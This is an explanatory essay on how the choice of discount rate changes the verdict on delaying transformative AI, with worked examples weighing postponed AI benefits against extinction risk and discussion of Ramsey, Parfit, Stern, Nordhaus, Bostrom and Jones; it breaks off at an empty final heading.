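# How discount rates change the verdict on delaying transformative AI

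## What is compared when transformative AI is delayed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Delaying it postpones whatever good it brings, but may also lower the chance that it kills everyone. Judging a delay therefore means weighing a loss in the next few years against a gain spread over centuries. Economists make such comparisons by discounting, which gives a benefit less weight the later it comes, and the rate at which that weight falls can change the verdict on a delay.

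The definition follows the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which began explaining its use of the term in 2016. Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the term misunderstood it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. The comparison is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes the objection that nobody has made it obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be. This looseness matters less for an appraisal of delay, which needs only a figure for how much better a year of human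 life becomes once the technology works.

### Delay and ban

A delay postpones the deployment of transformative AI by some years, unlike a permanent ban, which prevents it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an AI lab choosing its pace, contains the simplest version of a delay. The lab reaches every milestone later by the same amount of time and otherwise proceeds exactly as it would have without the delay.

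People often argue about whether to ban transformative AI when the actual choice is whether to delay it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats these questions separately in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He first compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. If people have 40 years left to live without it and 1,400 with it, launching gives them more expected life as long as the chance that everyone dies is below about 97%. That threshold doesn't tell us whether launching now is better than launching later. Bostrom then considers timing, which he compares to the decision of a patient who needs a dangerous operation and might postpone it until a safer method exists. Even a patient who would accept terrible odds rather than have no operation can sensibly wait a year for better odds.

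In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks when humanity should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simplest model, all the growth and extinction risk arrive at once, so the planner chooses how much AI to use but not when to launch it.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). He added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, as The Indian Express reported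 in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. An open letter in 2023 had asked all labs to pause for at least six months. Amodei did not sign it, and he still thinks the idea made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the day.

The essay also describes the harm of delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his own father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. Delaying AI by a year or two would mean the same kind of loss for every family in which someone dies during that time of a disease AI would have cured.

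People disagree about how long a delay would be long enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but asked the industry to slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a year or two falls well short, and argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

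Lifland's post shows why an appraisal of a delay should use the shift in the date on which transformative AI arrives, rather than the number of days written into a rule. Amodei had proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. The group's modelling projects that this rule, applied to every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks, with research otherwise continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. These are model outputs with wide uncertainty.

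### Present value

A discount factor is the weight, usually between zero and one, that an appraiser gives to a benefit because of its date. The benefit's present value is its size multiplied by that weight. Governments do this routinely. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* tells British officials to multiply each year's costs and benefits by that year's standard factor, so that they can express many years of them as one present value.

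Suppose the discount rate is 1% a year and a benefit of 100 units of welfare arrives in ten years. The discount factor is $1/1.01^{10}$, or about 0.905, so the present value is about 90.5 units. Discounting continuously instead of in yearly steps gives a factor of $e^{-0.01 \times 10}$, which is also about 0.905. The calculations below use continuous discounting because it makes the algebra shorter.

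A constant benefit of $u$ units a year that never stops, discounted at rate $\rho$, has a present value of $u/\rho$ (Jones values the future of humanity this way). At 1%, one unit a year forever is worth 100 units today, because a fund of 100 units earning 1% a year can pay out one unit every year without shrinking.

### Two losses with different shapes

Suppose humanity's welfare in a year without transformative AI is one unit, and a successful launch permanently doubles it to two units a year. If the launch is delayed by ten years, people get one unit a year instead of two during that decade, then two units a year afterward, as they would have without the delay. Because annual welfare stays constant after launch, the total loss is exactly ten years of improvement, or ten units before discounting. A 1% discount rate reduces this to 9.5 units, because most of the loss lies a few years in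 the future.

Extinction at launch is a different sort of loss because it removes two units a year in every year that would have followed, with a present value of 200 units. Half of that is the ordinary life, worth one unit a year, that people would have gone on living if nobody had launched AI. The other half is the benefits of AI. An appraiser who counts only the lost benefits therefore misses 100 of the 200 units.

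The timing of the losses matters as much as their size. All of the loss from delay falls within ten years, while more than a third of the extinction loss, even after discounting at 1%, lies over a century away. Raising the discount rate therefore shrinks the extinction loss by a much larger proportion than the loss from delay.

### The ten-year example

Yearly welfare is $u_0$ before a successful launch and $u_1$ after it. The launch risk, which is the one-off probability that deployment causes extinction, is $p_0$ today and $p_D$ after a delay of $D$ years. Welfare after extinction counts as zero.

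Launching now is worth

$$(1-p_0)\,\frac{u_1}{\rho}$$

and launching after $D$ years is worth

$$u_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\rho D}}{\rho} \;+\; e^{-\rho D}(1-p_D)\,\frac{u_1}{\rho}.$$

The first term of the second expression is the ordinary life that people lead while they wait. The second term is the same gamble as before, at a new level of risk, and discounted because it comes $D$ years later. (Bostrom's objective, in the version of his model that includes quality of life, reduces to this formula if one sets the yearly risk of death to zero both before and after the launch.)

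In the ten-year example, $u_0 = 1$, $u_1 = 2$, $p_0 = 10\%$ and $D = 10$. None of these is an estimate. The 10% is a round number that people in the field would recognise. The Indian Express mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 because he thought the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade was above 10%. A ten-year delay is much longer than Amodei asked for and closer to Lifland's "many years", and it is long enough for discounting to have a visible effect.

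When $\rho = 1\%$, launching now is worth $0.9 \times 200 = 180$ units. Waiting gives 9.5 units during the decade, plus 181 units multiplied by the chance that the later launch succeeds. The two options are equal when that chance is 94.2%. Waiting is therefore better if launch risk falls from 10% to below about 5.8%. The required risk reduction, meaning the fall in launch risk that makes the two options equal, is about 4.2 percentage points.

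| Choice, at ρ = 1% | Value of first ten years | Value of all later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, 10% risk | 17.1 | 162.9 | 180.0 |
| Wait ten years, risk still 10% | 9.5 | 162.9 | 172.4 |
| Wait ten years, risk down to 5.8% | 9.5 | 170.5 | 180.0 |
| Never launch | 9.5 | 90.5 | 100.0 |

A wait that teaches nobody anything costs 7.6 units. This is less than the 9.5 of the previous section because the benefits that people forgo were themselves uncertain: an immediate launch offers an expected 1.8 units a year, not two. Each percentage point of launch risk that the wait removes is worth about 1.8 units in return. Dividing the one by the other gives the 4.2 points. In symbols, the required risk reduction is

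$$p_0 - p_D = \left(1 - p_0 - \frac{u_0}{u_1}\right)\left(e^{\rho D} - 1\right),$$

which here is $0.4 \times 0.105$, or 0.042. Whether ten years of safety work would in fact take launch risk from 10% to below 5.8% is a question for people who study AI systems, and no discount rate can answer it.

The last row of the table shows a permanent ban, which is worth 100 units. An immediate launch beats it unless launch risk exceeds 50%. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount rate, because both streams begin today and run forever at a constant level, so changing $\rho$ scales both by the same proportion. The discount rate does affect the comparison between launching now and delaying, so showing that an immediate launch beats a ban at any discount rate doesn't establish whether it beats a ten-year delay.

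In practice, though, a temporary delay can become permanent. Among the ways a pause might backfire, Bostrom lists a temporary moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending without ever making it permanent. In the example, suppose the ten-year delay would lower launch risk to 5%, making it better than launching now by 1.4 units. If the delay then became a ban, people would end up with 100 units instead of 181, so a chance of just under 2% that this happens is enough to cancel the advantage. Even if the delay removed launch risk altogether, a 12% chance of a ban would cancel it. This seems to me the wrong reason to reject every delay, but a good reason to ask how a proposed delay would end.

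### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that welfare is constant before launch and constant after it. Real economies grow, and AI might make them grow much faster. If benefits keep compounding after launch, a ten-year delay leaves people worse off in every later year than they would have been without it, as well as during the decade of waiting.

The example also assumes that nothing else threatens humanity, so no war or engineered pandemic ends the wait early, and a civilisation that survives the launch survives forever. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats danger during the wait as the main harm of delay. In that paper, a pause stops the hazard of advancing further but leaves the hazard from the capability already reached. Another month of delay is worthwhile when the benefit of what the lab learns, which is the knowledge added times the hazard it protects against,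 exceeds the harm from another month's exposure. The exposure also shrinks as knowledge accumulates, so a long pause does less harm than its length in months would suggest. The ten-year example counts the loss from postponed benefits but leaves out this exposure.

The population is also constant, and the example counts the welfare of whoever is alive. If one person dies during the wait and another is born, total welfare stays the same. Bostrom counts only people who exist now, and those deaths make up much of the harm he sees in waiting.

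Growth and background danger enter the calculation later as two of the three components of discounting. Pure time preference ($\rho$) is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. The Ramsey formula adds a growth adjustment to this rate because an extra unit of consumption does less for people who are richer. The extinction hazard is the yearly probability that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. It lowers the value of a future benefit because nobody may be there to enjoy it.

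The 1% in the example is only pure time preference, which avoids double counting. Bostrom likewise excludes the chance of dying before a benefit arrives from his discount rate, because his model has a separate term for mortality. *Social time discounting* (Spackman, 2015) uses ρ for the combined rate and δ for pure time preference, so a reader who carries a ρ from one paper to another may include growth by mistake.

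## Valuing extinction and lost AI benefits in the same units

The ten-year example counts welfare and discounts it at the rate of pure time preference. Governments usually count money, and health economists often count years of life. Changing the unit requires changing the discount rate, because a dollar and a year of life lose value at different speeds as people grow richer.

Suppose pure time preference (ρ) is 1% a year, consumption growth (g) is 2% a year, and the curvature of utility (η) is 2. Curvature measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. At 2, an extra dollar does a quarter as much good for someone twice as rich. The Ramsey formula, $r = \rho + \eta g$, then gives a consumption discount rate of 5% a year, so a dollar that arrives in 50 years gets about 8% of the weight of a dollar today. Welfare is discounted only for pure time preference,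 at 1% a year, so welfare 50 years from now gets about 61% of the weight of welfare today.

Years of life should be discounted like welfare. If people will be richer in 50 years, that is a reason to care less about giving them another dollar, but not about whether they are alive. An official who converts deaths into dollars at today's price and then applies a 5% discount rate gives a death in 50 years about a seventh of the weight that the official's own assumptions imply.

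*How to value a person's life* (Broome, 2022) traces the two ways of valuing life to the 1960s and 1970s. Transport and environmental economists priced lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Health economists developed the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by the person's health.

### The price of a year of life

The value of a statistical life is the price that people put on small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and that total is the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that some researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay, while others look at spending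 on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or at how much more employers pay for risky work.

The value of a statistical life can be far higher than the amount a person would pay to avoid certain death. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites estimates by Hugonnier and colleagues of about $8.4 million for the former and only $447,000 for the latter, presumably because people can't pay more than they have.

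Jones turns the value of a statistical life into a price for one year. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left and a statistical life worth $10 million has about $250,000 for each remaining year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He writes this ratio as

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c},$$

where $u(c)$ is the welfare from being alive for a year at consumption $c$, and $u'(c)$ is the welfare from one more dollar. Dividing the first by the second turns a year's welfare into dollars, and dividing by $c$ turns the dollars into years of consumption. The ratio exceeds one because the last dollar a person spends in a year does much less good than the average dollar.

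The ratio of six is uncertain. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses consumption per person of $56,000, which would lower the ratio to about 4.5. Martin and Pindyck report that most estimates of the value of a statistical life are between 3 and 10 times lifetime consumption, but one study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist implies a value of only $3 million to $4 million.

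Jones also implicitly uses a discount rate of zero to get the ratio of six, because dividing $10 million by 40 years counts a year at age 79 as much as next year. If people discount their own future at 1%, 40 years are worth only 33 today, so each year must be worth about $303,000 for the total to reach $10 million, and the ratio rises to 7.6. At 3% it is almost 11. Anyone who uses Jones's ratio of six and then discounts life-years at 3% therefore undervalues each year by more than 40%.

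### What AI adds to a year of life

With 8 billion people, one unit of welfare in the ten-year example is 8 billion life-years at today's standard of living. The example assumes that AI doubles yearly welfare, and the ratio of six shows how hard that would be to do by making people richer.

If today's consumption is set to 1, Jones's utility function with a curvature of 2 and a ratio of six is $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$. A year of life yields 6 at today's consumption and would yield 7 at infinite consumption, so unlimited wealth raises yearly welfare by only a sixth. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), welfare has no upper limit, but it doubles only when consumption reaches about 400 times its present level.

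The assumed welfare gain from AI affects the appraisal of a delay more than most disputes about the discount rate would. If a successful launch raises yearly welfare by a sixth instead of doubling it, the risk reduction required to justify a ten-year wait at $\rho = 1\%$ falls from 4.2 percentage points to about 0.45. An appraiser who assumed the doubling only because AI would make everyone rich would overstate the required reduction about ninefold.

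Longer lives could double total yearly welfare. If births stay constant and people live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and total welfare doubles with it. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how long people live, and neither loses value as consumption rises.

### Three prices for extinction

One way to price extinction is to multiply the number of living people who would die by the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley do this for a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the measures to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe (defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points. They present the 0.1 figure as a low threshold that the measures plausibly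 meet, but do not fully defend it.

The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. The measures would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount at 7%, assuming that all the spending comes at the start of the decade and all the benefit at the end. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

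The result depends on the dollar value of a year of healthy life as well as on the discount rate. When they set that value at $100,000, an updated version of a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At Jones's $250,000, it would be worth about $1 trillion.

Even a 7% discount rate only halves the benefit in this method, because the discounting covers just the ten years before the catastrophe. The method leaves out everyone who would have been born afterwards. About 80% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025, but that total includes only the years the victims would have lived.

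Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out later generations. They argue that a policy based on the loss of those generations would justify extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. One burden they mention is very cautious regulation of technology, which might deprive people of cures for diseases. Policy would still reflect concern for later generations to the extent that living people are willing to pay for it, for instance by funding refuges from which civilisation could recover.

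Another way is to add up the discounted life-years of everyone who would have lived, including people not yet born. Suppose the population stays at 8 billion, and one person in 40 dies each year and is replaced by a newborn. People now alive then have 40 more years on average, as in Jones's calculation. If they all die today, their discounted loss in billions of life-years is

$$\int_0^\infty 8\,e^{-0.025t}e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{8}{0.025+\rho}.$$

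The loss to everyone, living and unborn, is $8/\rho$.

| Pure time preference | Lost by people now alive (billion life-years) | Lost by everyone (billion life-years) | Share borne by the living |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 145 | 267 | 55% |
| 1% | 229 | 800 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 308 | 8,000 | 4% |

Lowering the rate of pure time preference from 3% to 0.1% roughly doubles the loss to the living and multiplies the total loss by 30. The living bear half the loss when the rate equals the death rate, here 2.5%. Extinction is mainly a loss to the living when the rate is higher than that, and to later generations when it is lower. The model unrealistically assumes that the young die as often as the old, but this hardly affects the shares. If everyone instead lived exactly 80 years, with ages spread evenly, the living would bear 62% of the loss at a rate of 3%, 31% at 1% and 4% at 0.1%.

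Measuring in discounted life-years also gives different values to two disasters that are equally bad when measured by the value of a statistical life: the certain death of a tenth of humanity and a 10% chance that everyone dies. The planner in Jones's model considers them equally bad too, though Jones notes that many people instinctively disagree. At a 1% discount rate, and with births continuing at 200 million a year, the expected loss is 23 billion discounted life-years for the first disaster and 80 billion for the second.

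These sums use a single ρ to discount both the future years of people now alive and the lives of later generations. Cropper and Portney, in *Discounting and the Evaluation of Life-Saving Programs*, distinguish the lower weight a person may give their own old age from the weight a society must decide to give someone born in 2100. An appraiser could accept a discount rate of 1% within a lifetime and zero across generations. The loss to the living would stay at 229 billion life-years, but the loss to later generations would be infinite.

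Even at a fixed discount rate, the verdict on a delay can depend on whether people not yet born are counted. Assuming a successful launch halves mortality and births stay at 200 million a year, the population climbs towards 16 billion. Launch risk is still 10% and pure time preference 1%. If everyone is counted, a ten-year wait breaks even if it lowers launch risk by 2.7 percentage points. If only people now alive are counted, even a wait that removed the risk would be slightly worse than launching at once, because more than a fifth of them would die while waiting. It would yield 318 billion discounted life-years, against 320 billion from an immediate launch. That difference is small, and the model exaggerates deaths in the first decade, so a more realistic age structure could make the wait come out ahead. The gap between the two ways of counting is much larger than that error.

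The remaining method measures a threat by the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to remove it. Martin and Pindyck apply it to pandemics that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They value a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption. With a curvature of 2, one death is as bad as an 88% fall in that person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

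For pandemics that strike every 50 years on average and kill about 4% of people, they find society should be willing to give up around 10% of its consumption. If pandemics come twice as often and the economy is also less stable, the figure is 18%. Both results assume a pure time preference of 5% and a curvature of 3, so this method can justify a large sacrifice even at a rate that would make the distant future almost worthless.

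Their method also shows that multiplying large numbers of deaths by the value of a statistical life can produce sums nobody could pay. For the whole US population, the result is about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times their figure for the present value of 40 years of American GDP. They accept that this overstates what society would pay, and as a check they cut the value of a life to two or three times lifetime consumption. The willingness to pay to avoid pandemics then falls to between 4% and 9% of consumption, which is still far above current spending.

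The same problem arises with launch risk. Jones (2025) calculates that valuing a life at $10 million implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. At that rate, the 4.2-point reduction in the ten-year example would cost each American $420,000, or seven and a half years of consumption. The method works best for reductions of a fraction of a point, because paying for those doesn't change how much people value the next dollar.

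In Martin and Pindyck's model, people who die still produce some welfare through the wealth that passes to others. The model doesn't extend easily to extinction because no one would be left to inherit that wealth.

Jones's 2025 model does cover extinction. It calculates the best level of spending to reduce a 1% extinction risk from AI over ten years, when money can remove at most half of it. If only people alive today count, that level is 15.8% of GDP a year. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones assumes that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of an average adult, so this generation triples what is at stake. That matches the 8-billion example, where counting all future generations with a pure time preference of 1.25% also triples the loss.

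### Whether lives should take the money rate

Many economists would discount life-years at the same rate as money. Keeler and Cretin gave the best-known argument for this in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983). Suppose $1 million can save 100 lives this year, and money earns 3%. If the government invests the money for a year, it will have $1.03 million and can save 103 lives. Without discounting, 103 lives next year are better than 100 now, so the government should wait. The same reasoning applies every year, so the programme never starts. Discounting lives at 1% doesn't solve this, because 103 lives next year still count as about 102 today. The government stops preferring to wait only if it discounts lives at the full 3%.

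The argument assumes that money can save lives about as cheaply next year as it can now. For extinction risk, this assumption fails at launch. A fund for AI safety may grow at 3% a year, but if the launch kills everyone, the money can't save anyone afterwards. The option to postpone spending therefore gives little reason to discount the lives at stake in a launch at the rate of return on money.

A more general reply is that a year of life may be worth more money in the future. *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs* argues that the postponement paradox and two related arguments for equal rates hold only if the money value of health never changes. If incomes rise and people will pay more for a year of health, the discount rate for health should be lower than the rate for money. In the simplest case, the difference between the rates equals the growth rate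 of that value, so rates of 3% for money and 1.5% for health imply that the value of a healthy year grows by 1.5% a year. *Accounting for country- and time-specific values in the economic evaluation* uses this relation to infer the growth a guideline assumes from the rates it recommends, though the guideline's writers may never have intended that assumption.

*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* reports that recommended discount rates for health effects generally range from 1.5% to 5%, and that international guidelines commonly use 3% for both costs and health effects. Some governments accept a lower rate for health than for money.

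The Ramsey formula shows how much lower the rate should be if the theory behind it is right. A year of life in year $t$ is worth $u(c_t)/u'(c_t)$ dollars at that time. A dollar in year $t$ has a weight today of $e^{-\rho t}u'(c_t)/u'(c_0)$. Multiplying them gives

$$e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{u(c_t)}{u'(c_0)}.$$

Growth lowers the weight on future dollars and raises the dollar value of a year of life by the same factor, so the value of a future dollar, $u'(c_t)$, cancels. The weight on a future year of life then reflects only pure time preference and a small increase because life is somewhat better for richer people. An appraiser can therefore discount money at 5% and still give future lives nearly the weight they get at 1%, provided the dollar value of a life rises as it should in theory.

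The evidence doesn't fit this well. With a curvature of 2 and a ratio of six, the value of a life-year should rise by about 2.2% for each 1% rise in income. Martin and Pindyck report estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.5% to 0.6%, and cite Kaplow's finding that a response this low is inconsistent with any curvature above 1. Either people's choices about risk are a poor guide to how the value of life changes with income, or the curvature economists use for money doesn't describe how people trade money against survival.

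In the 8-billion example, this disagreement greatly changes the share of the loss from extinction that the living bear. If the value of a life-year grows at 1.1% a year, as those estimates imply with 2% growth, a 5% discount rate for money becomes 3.9% for life-years, and the living bear 61% of the loss. If an agency keeps the value constant and applies the full 5%, the living bear 67%. If the value rises as the theory requires, the rate for life-years is close to 1%, and the living bear less than a third.

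## Choosing a rate of pure time preference

The ten-year example has so far discounted welfare at 1% a year, without any argument for that number. Specialists who publish on discounting recommend rates of pure time preference from 0% to 8%. At 0%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile even if it makes AI only very slightly safer. Once the rate is a little above 2%, no safety gain is large enough to justify the delay.

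### The ten-year example at other rates

The table repeats the calculation for five rates. One unit is a year of humanity's welfare at its present level, and launch risk today is still 10%.

| ρ | Value of the future after a safe launch | Cost of a ten-year wait that teaches nothing | Value of each point of risk removed | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 8.0 | 19.8 | 0.4 points |
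| 0.5% | 400 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 points |
| 1% | 200 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 points |
| 2% | 100 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 8.9 points |
| 3% | 67 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 14.0 points (impossible) |

Raising the rate of pure time preference from 0.1% to 2% reduces the loss from a ten-year delay by only 9%, but it reduces the value of removing each percentage point of risk by 96%, because at 0.1% most of that value lies centuries away.

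At 3%, the wait would have to lower launch risk by 14 percentage points to be worthwhile, but the total risk is only 10 points. At rates above about 2.2%, an appraiser would launch today even if ten more years of work were certain to make the technology completely safe. A higher rate always counts against waiting in this example, though Bostrom's timing model includes cases where it favors waiting.

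The required reduction in launch risk depends on the rate multiplied by the length of the delay, so waiting a century at 0.1% requires the same 4.2-point reduction as waiting ten years at 1%. Short delays can therefore be justified at much higher rates. An appraiser who uses 3% must reject the ten-year delay but could accept a one-year delay, which is closer to what Amodei asked for, if it lowered launch risk by 1.2 points.

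These figures assume that a successful launch doubles yearly welfare. If it raised welfare by only a sixth, the required reduction at 2% would be just under one point instead of 8.9, and a ten-year wait could break even at rates up to 12%. If it raised welfare tenfold, the required reduction at 1% would be 8.4 points, and above 1.2% no reduction would be enough. Two appraisers who both use 2% can therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much AI would raise welfare.

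### Arguments for a rate near zero

Frank Ramsey, the mathematician for whom the Ramsey formula is named, thought that its first term, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed the practice on weak imagination.

Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, examines six arguments for a social discount rate and rejects them all, a case he later made again with the economist Tyler Cowen. In general, he objects that people use dates as a stand-in for other things. Distant benefits are often less certain, or go to richer people, or come too late for anyone to reinvest them. Each of these can be a good reason to give a benefit less weight. But none of these reasons grows by a fixed percentage every year, and an appraiser who relies on a discount rate will keep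 discounting where the reason doesn't apply. For instance, people can't reinvest their enjoyment of beautiful countryside, so they lose no return if it comes later.

Because the discount compounds, a rate of 5% a year makes one death next year outweigh about 280 million deaths 400 years from now. (Parfit puts the figure at over a billion, but reaching that takes about 425 years.) Parfit accepts that we may expect fewer deaths from a danger 400 years away, because people may have found a remedy by then, but this is no reason to think that the deaths which do occur matter less.

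The economist Nicholas Stern took almost the same position in his 2007 review of climate change. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* attributes his entire 0.1% rate to the risk of human extinction, so adding extinction risk to that rate would count the risk twice.

The main difficulty with a rate near zero is how much people now alive would have to save. In a numerical illustration of Ramsey's own theory, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it. Spending the other £200 gives the family only 3 units of utility out of a possible 8, but its savings bring forward the day when people reach the maximum. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

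Delaying AI can be just as demanding. At a rate of 0.1%, a 100-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers launch risk by more than 4.2 percentage points, although nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended.

Parfit thinks that people who object to such sacrifices should say directly that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones. An appraiser could apply this limit by capping the length of a delay. Raising the discount rate is a poor substitute, because it also reduces the value of protection that requires no extra sacrifice. In the example, raising the rate from 0.1% to 2% to spare living people a long delay would also cut by 95% the value of safety work that causes no delay.

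### Rates inferred from markets

William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, infers how people weigh the future against the present from how much they choose to save, given the return on investments. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) describes Stern and Nordhaus as the two ends of the climate debate, with consumption discount rates of 1.4% and 4.5%. A dollar of benefit a century from now is worth about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and about 1 cent at Nordhaus's.

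These are rates for money, but the ten-year example uses a rate for welfare. To convert one to the other, an appraiser must subtract the growth term. The result depends heavily on curvature, so the same market rate can support either verdict on the delay. Suppose the market rate is 4.5% and consumption grows by 2% a year. With a curvature of 1, pure time preference is 2.5%, and no safety gain justifies the ten-year delay. With a curvature of 2, it is 0.5%, and a gain of 2.1 points is enough.

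Nordhaus described curvature as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations. In an exchange that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, Stern and his co-author Taylor replied that this aversion should then apply within a generation too. At a curvature of 3, an extra dollar does 125 times as much good for a person with a fifth of someone else's resources. A transfer from the richer person to the poorer one would be worthwhile even if more than 99% of the money were lost on the way. Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus supported redistribution on that scale.

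The inferred rate also depends on which investment is used. Drupp and colleagues report that government bonds have returned an average of 1.8% a year after inflation since 1900. With a curvature of 1 and growth of 1.7%, that leaves 0.1% for pure time preference, which is Stern's number. But people also save as a precaution against bad times, which lowers the return on safe assets. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate by Christian Gollier that this effect averages about one percentage point worldwide. Adding it back raises pure time preference to 1.1%, and the required reduction in the ten-year example rises from 0.4 to 4.7 points.

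Even a precise estimate would describe only people who are alive to save and borrow, not later generations, and much of it would reflect how those people plan their own lives. Parfit distinguishes whether a government should override a majority that cares little about the distant future from whether that majority is right to care so little. The argument that a democratic government ought to follow its citizens' preferences answers only the first question. A market rate is therefore a reasonable choice for an official who has to apply the public's preferences, but a weak basis for working out what those preferences should be.

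### Preference for one's own generation

Kenneth Arrow thought that morality allows people a limited preference for their own generation, much as it allows parents to put their own children first. A person can hold this view while agreeing that welfare in 2300 is as valuable as welfare now. Mogensen takes a similar view in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*. He notes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate, and suggests that they may have neglected this kind of reason.

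An obvious objection is that people a century from now are mostly strangers to any one person alive today. Mogensen answers, in a passage that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, that they are not strangers to us collectively. The next generation consists of our children, and later generations are more and more distantly related to us. He concedes that distance in time only roughly tracks distance in the family tree, which is what counts here.

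Parfit had already argued that discounting by kinship should level off. He allowed that our children should perhaps concern us more than our grandchildren, but he saw little reason why the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth.

The verdict on a delay changes greatly if the discount on future welfare levels off. Suppose the weight on future welfare falls by 1% a year for 150 years and then stays at about 22%, and humanity lasts 10,000 years if it survives the launch. The required reduction for a ten-year wait is then about 0.17 points, compared with 4.2 if the weight keeps falling by 1% a year. Strongly favouring the next few generations therefore gives nearly the same answer as a rate close to zero, as long as the favouritism stops growing.

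Parfit's other objection is that kinship discounting should not apply to grave harms. A government may favour its own citizens when it hands out benefits, but it may not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. By the same reasoning, a generation may not discount deaths that it causes in later ones. This objection has less force against a risky AI launch, because the people the launch would kill are alive at the time and kinship discounting already gives them almost full weight. Most of the disputed value belongs to people who would never be born, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to create someone harms that person.

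Beard and Kaczmarek defend a preference for present welfare on different grounds. People can get help only from their contemporaries and those who came before them, so future people have more potential helpers than people alive now. Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to a disaster in a mine with two shafts, A and B, joined by a one-way tunnel from A to B. Miners in A can help the injured in either shaft, but miners in B can help only those in B. If everyone cared equally about all the injured, those in B would get more care, so the miners in A should favour the injured in A.

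This reasoning works for problems that later people can solve for themselves, such as poverty in 2200, but not for extinction at launch, because nobody would be alive afterwards to make up for our failure to prevent it. An appraiser could therefore accept the argument and still give later generations full weight in a decision about launch risk. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that preferring present to future welfare probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk. A constant discount rate does weaken that case, as the table shows, so their conclusion can hold only for a preference that doesn't discount at a constant rate.

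### What specialists recommend

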